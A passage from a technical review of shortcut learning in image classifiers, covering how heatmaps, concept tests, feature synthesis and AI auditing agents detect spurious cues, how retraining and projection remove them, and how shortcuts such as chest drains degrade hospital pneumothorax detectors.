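They then made heatmaps of images containing the tag and compared each one with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high:

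| Heatmap method | Bone age, classifier uses the tag | Bone age, classifier ignores it | Dog breeds, classifier uses the tag | Dog breeds, classifier ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag even when the classifier ignored it. On the dog photographs, these false alarms scored nearly the same as the heatmaps for classifiers that use the tag, so the latter's scores are less encouraging than they look on their own. With the input gradient, the false alarm matched the ideal map slightly better than the true alarm did. A developer who saw a bright tag in one of these heatmaps would have learned very little about whether the classifier used it.

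Somebody who doesn't know about the tag may also have no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heatmaps of untagged images from the two kinds of classifier. For bone age, three of the four methods gave heatmaps that were only weakly similar between the two kinds (0.35 to 0.39). This difference would be hard to use, because a developer usually has one classifier and no sound version to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

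The blurred background was even harder to find, and the heatmap methods didn't reliably reveal it even in images that contained it. TCAV, the concept test described earlier, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it did poorly on the blur. When the planted cue was missing from the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts didn't reveal the problem.

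*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score that works for every type of explanation. But people can miss information that an explanation contains, so the question also needs tests with people.

### Participants with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

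| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Biased classifier, no warning | Biased classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, since no unwarned group's median rating fell below the middle of the scale. This is a little harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores did lower unwarned participants' rating of the biased classifier by a point without changing their rating of the sound one. Still, a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the classifier. Only participants who had both a warning and a test for the named concept rejected it.

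A rating is also an indirect measure of whether people found the shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that participants in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which features mattered to the classifier.

Their pictures showed two imaginary animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differed in leg position. In a narrow range of leg positions the two were impossible to tell apart, and within that range the team made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also linked to the class, but the background colour was not. After training, the team changed one feature at a time and confirmed that the network relied mostly on the legs, then on the animal's colour, and less on shape.

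They randomly assigned 240 people to three kinds of help, and kept 192 after removing careless or confused answers. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by how confident the network was in each class, with no explanation at all. Another saw pictures edited step by step to change the network's answer. The third saw heatmaps of concepts that a program had found inside the network. Participants then marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would score 50%:

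| Help | All five features | Leg position | Animal's colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Edited pictures | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Edited pictures were not clearly better overall than sorting the originals, since the difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance. They did help with colour, the planted cue that people found hardest to see. However, the edits also changed the colour of the background, about a fifteenth as much as they changed the leg position, and some participants noticed this and mistook it for a cue.

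Participants using the concept heatmaps did worse than guessing. The heatmaps often highlighted the whole animal, which could have meant that its legs, colour or shape mattered. Participants expected a relevant feature to be fully highlighted every time.

In their written answers, some participants ruled out colour because they had seen both red and blue animals of each kind, and most who reasoned this way missed the cue. But real cues usually have exceptions, such as the sheep without grass or the patient with a pacemaker and a normal heart. The participants also had an easier task than a developer does, because the questionnaire named the five features.

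Some later studies give participants even more help. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the researchers told participants about wolves and snow in the instructions before asking them to mark irrelevant concepts, and had put some likely spurious concepts on one of the lists. A study like this can show whether people recognise a bad concept when asked to look for one, but not whether they would look without being asked.

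Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied a classifier's answers and then tried to predict new ones. Those who were given uninformative explanations became worse at predicting the answers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training might help people spot a shortcut, because clinicians know which parts of an X-ray should matter. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also received heatmaps, which for the biased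 models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| Help | Change in accuracy, in points (73.0% without AI) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing software, and each saw only three cases from a biased model. The result is therefore a fair test of whether doctors will catch a shortcut in the course of their work, but it is a poor guide to what a team could find with hundreds of heatmaps and a week to study them.

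Good evidence on this is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

### Planted marks on chest X-rays

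If people struggle to find a shortcut, the heatmaps may be part of the reason. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared six explanation methods on classifiers trained to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert images. They marked 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and none of the negative ones, with a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a dark slanting edge across the bottom.

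They then took test images in which adding the mark reversed the classifier's answer, and measured how much of the mark lay in the brightest 10% of the heatmap. In a random heatmap, that region would contain about 10% of the mark. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when the mark was removed, as it should.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, perhaps because a small tag fits inside one of the patches that SHAP hides and a long line doesn't. Guided backpropagation highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the classifier had learned to use them, which is consistent with the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network. But their scores come from a program that knew where the mark was, and the researchers name tests with people as the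 next step.

Attri-Net is a classifier designed to explain itself. For each disease, a generator works out what it would have to add to an X-ray, pixel by pixel, to make it look like one from a patient without the disease:

*x̂* = *x* + M(*x*),

where *x* is the X-ray, M(*x*) the map of changes and *x̂* the result. A simple linear rule then makes the diagnosis from M(*x*) alone, so anything that affects the answer has to appear in the map. During training, the program also learns an average map for the positive and negative images of each disease. These averages give a picture of the whole class.

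In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) tested the class pictures by printing the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with cardiomegaly. The text was legible in the class picture for cardiomegaly, so a viewer would not need to suspect the shortcut beforehand to notice it. The brightest 10% of that picture covered 74.7% of the text. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for oedema (fluid in the lungs), so it had affected the diagnosis of a second condition, although the team had tied it only to cardiomegaly. They attribute this to a correlation between the two conditions.

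This is one of the clearest successes with a planted cue, but it depended on the text always being in the same place, so that averaging preserved it. Averaging would probably blur out a ruler that can appear anywhere on a skin image, and Sun and colleagues expect their method to work more easily where the anatomy has a fixed position, as in chest X-rays. Attri-Net is itself a classifier, so a hospital can't apply it to one it has already bought. In these tests it was almost as accurate as a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.873 on CheXpert against 0.875.

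Real devices are harder to locate than printed text. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study in which Saporta, Rajpurkar, Lungren and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the correct regions, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average its regions overlapped the correct ones 24% less than the benchmark radiologists' did. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

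One of the ten findings was CheXpert's "support devices" label. The classifier detected devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on a device in only 35.5% of the images. If a heatmap often misses devices when the classifier's task is to detect them, it may well miss a device that the classifier uses as a shortcut to something else. However, the heatmap may not be at fault. The classifier in *PRISM* seemed to detect devices from fluid around the lungs, and a heatmap of such a classifier would correctly highlight the fluid.

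### Forks, spoons and potted plants

Feature visualisation and related methods should have an advantage here, since they don't need an image that contains the cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with trojans, which are deliberately planted links between a trigger and a wrong answer. They retrained an ImageNet network so that, for example, a fork in the picture made it more likely to answer "cicada". Of the 12 triggers, four were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were whole-image styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects.

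The first test ran 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch. Most of the heatmaps matched the patch's position barely better than a simple edge detector did.

They then tried nine methods that synthesise or search for images likely to trigger a class. For each method, a hundred people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. No method's average score exceeded 50%. The popular Fourier version of feature visualisation showed no convincing success, while a version that generates the picture with a small network was among the best methods. Images of the class logit were more useful than images of the internal neurons that contributed to it. No method helped people recognise the styles.

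A year later, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported better results on the same network. One entry set a new record in the multiple-choice test. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag". Two of the five teams named all four, and two named three.

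This shows that experts can find an unknown cue, at least when it is a recognisable object and they know that one exists. Both perfect entries also compared the altered network with a normal one. *TextCAVs* (2024), for instance, uses CLIP to turn words into concept directions, and its competition entry looked for words that affected the altered network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. A developer looking for an accidental shortcut rarely has a clean network for comparison.

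Tagade and Rumbelow found three of the four triggers with Prototype Generation, but they first had to change its objective. Maximising the logit tended to produce the stronger, natural features of the class, which obscured the triggers. An accidental cue that is weaker than the core feature could be missed in the same way.

Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real shortcuts may be harder to find. Real shortcuts are also less surprising than a trojan such as a fork in a picture of a cicada. Grass around a sheep looks normal, so a person may see it in every synthesised image without suspecting that the classifier uses it.

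### Programs that form and test hypotheses

Because a specific suspicion makes a shortcut much easier to find, some researchers have tried to generate suspicions automatically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA examines the images that score highest for a class, proposes a feature that might matter, and tests it by generating and editing images. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature and checks whether the scores differ as predicted. If they don't, it starts again, and it usually finishes after two to four rounds.

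Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of similar programs without the final check. On ten further models with two dependences each, SAIA found both in four of the five models that needed both features together, but in only one of the five where either feature was enough. The researchers think it stopped looking after finding one.

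Each artificial model was built by combining an object detector with a second detector, usually guided by a written description of the feature, rather than by training on skewed data. Every cue was therefore one that could be described in words. SAIA also did worse when the dependence contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men, probably because the language model's learned associations limited the hypotheses it tried. Much stronger language models released since then may well do better.

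When applied to real models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A car using such a detector could miss someone crossing elsewhere. The evidence for the YOLOv8 finding comes from generated images, however, and Li and colleagues accept that the quality of these images limits the method.

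Two papers differ in how much the auditor must know in advance. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a trained network for concept directions that may be spurious, without labels for the cue. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts from known sensitive attributes, then alters the image regions linked to them to see whether the model's performance changes.

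### From a search to a test

A person checking heatmaps can only notice a cue in an image that contains it. If a mark appears in 1% of a class's images, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one. If it appears in a fifth of them, as the copyright tag does in the horse pictures, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance. To find rare cues, a person therefore needs a view of the whole class, such as Attri-Net's averages or a list of the most important features. Sometimes the clue is that an expected feature is missing from the list. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" in one ImageNet network included a sled.

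Class-level views work best for cues with a recognisable form. Blur and artistic style have no outline or single location, and nearly every method tested failed to help people identify them, even when the correct answer was among the options.

The task is much easier once someone suspects a particular cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps of images that contain the cue, for the class that cue is thought to indicate. But their heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the classifier ignored, so it is safer to add the cue to images from other classes and count how many of the classifier's answers switch. They used this test to decide which of their own classifiers were biased.

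## Removing a cue once it is found

Once a test has confirmed that a classifier relies on a cue, developers can change the training images, the training procedure or the finished network. Adding new images takes the most work but requires no access to the network's internals. Editing a finished network requires no retraining, but it only removes the network's use of the cue, and the network may never have learned a good alternative to it.

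### Changing the training images

The most direct remedy is to collect counterexamples, such as sheep in barns or X-rays that show a chest drain and a healthy lung. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by adding images of female doctors and male nurses to their training set. Counterexamples can be scarce in medicine, and Jabbour and colleagues instead had some success by first training their network on other chest X-rays.

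Developers can also balance the images they already have by discarding some. In the 95%/85% example, the cue suggests the wrong class in only 500 of 10,000 images. A balanced set would contain those 500 and 500 of the others, so developers would lose 90% of the data.

Balancing a dataset by discarding images wastes more data when there are two cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the class in 95% of the training images. Both cues mismatch the class in only 0.25% of images, so balancing all the combinations leaves 1% of the data. A network trained on such a balanced set classified 71.1% of images with the original mix correctly, compared with 97.6% after ordinary training.

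Cropping works when the cue lies well away from the core feature. It reduced the errors of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap classifier, but Dack and Dai could still identify the source of a chest X-ray after cropping it to the lungs. A pacemaker's wires run into the heart, so cropping out the whole device would also remove part of the heart.

Developers can add copies of training images with the cue removed, which programs such as FastDiME can produce, or put the cue into images of every class so that it no longer indicates any of them. Li and colleagues tried the second approach on a cue they had discovered in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. After they retrained the model's last layer with watermarks on random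 images, the drop was 5.8 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) automates the editing with a "lens", which alters a small part of each image before classification. A classifier trained on ImageNet pictures with a planted watermark scored 61.0% on clean pictures with the lens and 52.4% without it. When the training pictures had no planted cue, the lens lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.1%. Users don't have to identify the cue, but for one cue tested, the lens worked best when its main setting roughly matched the share of the image the cue covered. The method is designed for small marks, not backgrounds.

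### Changing the training procedure

Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss:

min over *W* of max over *g* of (1/*N*_g) Σ ℓ(*yᵢ*, f(*xᵢ*; *W*)).

Here *g* is a combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. *N*_g is the number of images in that group, and the sum runs over those images. In the 95%/85% example, a classifier that follows the cue gets 100% right in the groups where the cue is correct and 0% in the others. A classifier that follows the core feature gets 85% in every group, so it has the higher worst-group accuracy even though its average accuracy is lower.

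This method can fail if a large network memorises the exceptions, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation, which limits memorisation. The method also needs some exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect, in which case the groups that matter most are empty.

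Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer on balanced data. It requires the network to have learned the core feature, even if that feature has little effect on its predictions. For two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only about 4,000 weights, so a small balanced set can be enough.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared these methods with two others, averaging the results over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

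| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
| Worst-group training | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Cue removed from the image | 94.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 63.8% |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 77.3% |

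Last-layer retraining did nearly as well as worst-group training, with a smaller loss of average accuracy. But on Waterbirds the background still shifted the classifier's probabilities, though less often far enough to change the answer. Wang and Lu measured how far the probabilities for an image were from those for a copy without the cue, and last-layer retraining reduced this distance only from 0.89 to 0.61. (The scale is slightly unclear, because an uncorrected network should score 1 by the paper's definition.)

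To find out why, they replaced the activations at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with those from the copy without the cue. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the logit. Beyond a median of 57–66% of the way through the network, replacing them had little effect because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Their method, Evidence Reset, replaces the activations before that point and reduced the distance to 0.14. However, it needs a mask showing where the cue is in every image, even when the classifier is in use.

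### Penalising reliance on the cue

A developer who can mark the cue's pixels in the training images can penalise the network for responding to them. A method called Right for the Right Reasons adds a second term to the loss:

ℓ(*y*, f(*x*)) + λ Σⱼ (*mⱼ* · ∂log f(*x*)/∂*xⱼ*)²,

where *mⱼ* is 1 if pixel *j* belongs to the cue and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the network may lose useful features too. A small derivative also doesn't guarantee that the answer would stay the same if the whole cue disappeared.

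Marking pixels by hand is slow, and it is impossible for a cue such as extra brightness, which has no pixels of its own. A related method penalises the network's response to a change along the cue's concept direction. It only requires each image to be labelled for whether the cue is present.

Penalties of this type don't always work. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examines cases where the shortcut is correlated with other variables. When the penalty failed, the correlation between the model's predictions and the shortcut approached 1, and the model performed worse on test data.

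### Projecting out a concept direction

Projection changes the activations of a finished network while it processes an image:

a′(*x*) = a(*x*) − c(*x*)h,

where a(*x*) is the list of activations in one layer, h the concept direction and c(*x*) the amount to remove. A common choice of c(*x*) brings the activation along h to its average for images without the cue.

In the earlier example with two neurons, adding a pacemaker changes only the first neuron, so h is (1, 0). That neuron also responds to bright bone. If its average without a pacemaker is 1, projection changes an X-ray with a pacemaker from (3, 1) to (1, 1), as intended. But it also changes an X-ray with very bright bone from (3, 3) to (1, 3), which removes part of the response to the bone. This loss of a valid feature entangled with the cue is called collateral damage.

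A conditional variant first checks whether the cue is present and changes only the images that contain it. In the example, the direction (1, −1) separates the two images, so the variant would change only the pacemaker image.

Pahde and colleagues tested these corrections on three of their planted cues: the dark circle on skin images, the timestamp on bowel images and the extra brightness in chest X-rays. They measured accuracy on clean images and on images of every class with the cue added. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

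| Correction | Skin, clean | Skin, with cue | Bowel, clean | Bowel, with cue | Chest, clean | Chest, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 84% | 51% | 97% | 82% | – | – |
| Penalty on concept direction | 86% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| Projection | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| Conditional projection | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

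The penalty on the concept direction worked best, bringing accuracy on images with the cue close to that on clean images for the bowel and chest data. Projection also greatly improved accuracy on images with the cue, but it lowered accuracy on clean chest X-rays by 9 percentage points. With the cue equally common in both classes, plain projection would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of the X-rays had it. The conditional variant avoided the drop on clean X-rays and improved accuracy on images with the cue just as much.

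Results varied between networks. In a VGG16, plain projection cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the conditional variant kept it at 84%. In a vision transformer, neither form of projection nor the penalty on the concept direction raised accuracy on images with the cue by more than 7 points. The penalty on marked pixels raised that accuracy from 27% to 59% on skin images.

Projection did best on heart recordings with planted static noise. It cut the share of these recordings wrongly labelled as showing thickened heart muscle from 43% to 2%, without reducing accuracy on clean recordings.

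The chest X-ray experiment removed the brightness cue, but Pahde and colleagues didn't report a correction for pacemakers. Pacemakers are harder to detect inside a network, so a conditional correction would probably miss some of them and alter some X-rays without one.

### Cues that return in another form

If training continues after a correction, the network can learn to represent the cue differently. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, studied this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They made a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image, so rebalancing and worst-group training had no mismatched images to use.

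Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The team took 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and used the average difference in activations between the two backgrounds as the background's direction. Penalising reliance on that direction in the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

When the penalised direction stayed fixed during training, the network began to represent the background along another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the penalised direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

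More thorough removal can also leave the information in place. The team applied LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear detector could use, to a middle layer during training. Afterwards, a newly trained linear detector had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, but a nonlinear one still scored above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within the next two layers. A low score on a concept detector is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, and developers should also test the classifier on images with the cue changed.

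### AI agents that judge the features

Fel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could choose what to remove. They trained classifiers on 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert to detect a collapsed lung. In these X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of an existing X-ray network into 12,288 features, and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes.
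2. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. It rated the feature from 0 (evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (spurious).
3. They used the features rated 8 or higher to sort another 600 X-rays by how strongly they showed the suspected cues, and computed directions from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring images.
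4. They trained a new final layer with a penalty on reliance along those directions.

The team tried two sets of instructions. When told about the drains, the agent selected 24 features. When given only a general description of spurious cues, it selected 38, including features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. With either set of instructions, several versions of the agent-guided penalty matched or exceeded the balanced-data result. The result with the general instructions is more impressive, because nobody had told the agent which cue to look for.

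The evidence is still limited. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so a score of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, and small improvements on the balanced result mean little. With two classes, 56% is also barely better than guessing. The result also depended on drain labels, which the team used to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the settings on validation data. Only the last layer was trained, so the way the network represented the drain could not change.

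### When another cue takes over

Images often contain several cues, and removing one can increase reliance on another. Li and colleagues showed this on UrbanCars by giving the training methods labels for the background but not for the object beside the car. The table gives accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set, then the drop in percentage points when one or both cues pointed the wrong way:

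| Method | Same mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Worst-group training, background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Balanced subset, background labelled | 92.6% | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labelled | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Worst-group training, both labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

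All three methods that used only background labels reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. Labelling only the object reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background. Gradient starvation is a likely explanation. Once the background no longer lowers the loss, the network can lower it more by relying on the object, which still matches the label in 95% of images. The corrected classifiers did better than the original when both cues were wrong, but worse when only the object was wrong.

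Training on edited images can also make a classifier rely more on another cue. When a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs with altered textures, it relied less on texture but more on the watermark associated with the carton class, which remained visible or stood out more after the edits.

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of edit and another layer that sets the weight of each. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but developers must know every cue in advance and have a way to edit it.

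*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* notes that existing methods assume the possible shortcuts are already known or can be found with tools such as heatmaps. It proposes first identifying the relevant shortcuts efficiently, then using them to build a more robust model.

Other methods use the mistakes a network makes early in training to guess which images are exceptions. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the first network was trained. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mostly on the background, and the corrected classifier depended more on the object than an ordinary one did. After two passes, the first network used both cues about equally, and the corrected classifier depended more on the background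 than an ordinary one did. Li and colleagues decided when to stop training by using validation images with both cues labelled, so even these methods needed someone to identify the cues.

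## What shortcuts mean for use in hospitals and elsewhere

Hospitals often buy a classifier to find undiagnosed patients. A classifier that relies on chest drains or pacemakers does best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and worst on the patients the hospital wanted to find. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls this a risk to patient safety.

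### Untreated patients

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of collapsed lungs when the X-ray shows a drain and 60% when it doesn't. In the developer's test set, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. In a clinic that screens for undiagnosed cases, 5% do. All these percentages are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

| | Test set | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 2,000 | 2,000 |
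| Of these, with a drain | 1,600 | 100 |
| Missed, with a drain | 80 | 5 |
| Missed, without a drain | 160 | 760 |
| Overall sensitivity | 88% | about 62% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Its overall sensitivity is a weighted average of 95% for patients with a drain and 60% for those without, so it falls when fewer patients have one. A clinic that relied on the developer's 88% would expect 240 missed cases but have 765, nearly all of them in untreated patients.

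The assumed 80% is realistic. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, collected 1,476 X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) who were lying down, and 73% already had a tube in the chest. Only 13% of the 4,782 comparison patients had one. The team ran a public version of CheXNet, a well-known research network trained on the NIH collection, and compared different groups of patients. The ranges cover small, medium and large pneumothoraces:

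| Patients with a pneumothorax | Patients without one | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No tube | Tube | 0.48–0.59 |
| All | All | 0.72–0.82 |
| Tube | No tube | 0.80–0.88 |

If CheXNet had used only the tube, the scores in the top row would be close to 0, because the tube would have given the wrong answer for every patient. A score near 0.5 suggests that the evidence from the tube roughly cancelled out the evidence from the lung. Even for the largest pneumothoraces, which should be the easiest to see, the score was only 0.55.

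Many hospitals use software like CheXNet to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. With an AUROC of about 0.5, CheXNet would put a patient with an untreated pneumothorax behind a patient with a tube and no pneumothorax in the queue about half the time.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 X-rays from an emergency unit, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with the 0.89 its developers had originally published. Trainee radiologists, judging together, reached 0.96, and trainees from other specialties reached 0.84.

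Shortcuts can also harm patients who have already been treated. Doctors X-ray patients who have a chest drain to see whether the lung has re-expanded. A classifier that responds to the drain may keep reporting a collapsed lung after the lung has healed.

### Products in hospital use

CheXNet is not a commercial product. Evaluations of products also find that performance varies between groups of patients, but it is harder to tell why.

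Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* describes a study by Hillis and colleagues that comes closest to documenting a shortcut. Their pneumothorax detector worked well across most subgroups, but specificity sometimes fell below 80% when the X-ray showed something that often accompanies a pneumothorax, such as a rib fracture, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery. The researchers suspect that the model treated these findings as signs of the pneumothorax itself. A broken rib can puncture a lung, so it is real evidence, and the model's error would be giving it too much weight. Since the study compared different patients, the X-rays with these findings may simply have been harder to read.

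Other weaknesses can be explained without shortcuts. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans to check a commercial program on patients lying down. The program found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces but only 44.9% of small ones, which are hard for anyone to see in that position. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* reports that another product, approved for sale in Europe, did worse on X-rays taken at the bedside than on those of patients standing up. Like the drain, the size of the pneumothorax and the patient's position affect how well a program does, so its overall score depends on which patients are in the test set.

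RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a comparison of four commercial AI tools with radiologists on 2,040 X-rays from Danish hospitals. When the tools reported a pneumothorax, they were right 56–86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists. The tools also did worse on X-rays with several findings. This may be because they use one finding to predict another, but such X-rays are also harder to read.

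High accuracy can hide poor detection where disease is rare. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* evaluated a chest X-ray program in primary care, where most patients have not yet had a diagnosis. Averaged over the conditions the program looked for, accuracy was 95% and specificity 98%, but sensitivity was only 48% (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). These figures are consistent with a condition being present in only about 6% of the individual checks, in which case a program that never reported anything would have been about 94% accurate.

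These products can still be useful. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting* reports that radiologists in Cleveland, Ohio, completed their reports faster with a pneumothorax tool. But Morton's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* explains that the X-rays with and without AI came from different machines, so the software may not account for the whole improvement.

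How much harm a mistake does depends on what the hospital uses the software for. Researchers have tested AI for clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist. With the threshold set to catch at least 98% of abnormal images, the AI could clear between a quarter and a half of the normal ones, and it made fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports. But one of the researchers, Dr Plesner, is quoted by RSNA as saying that the AI's mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. If software that clears X-rays relies on a treatment device as a sign of disease, no radiologist will check the X-rays of the untreated patients it misses.

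### A false alarm after a pacemaker implant

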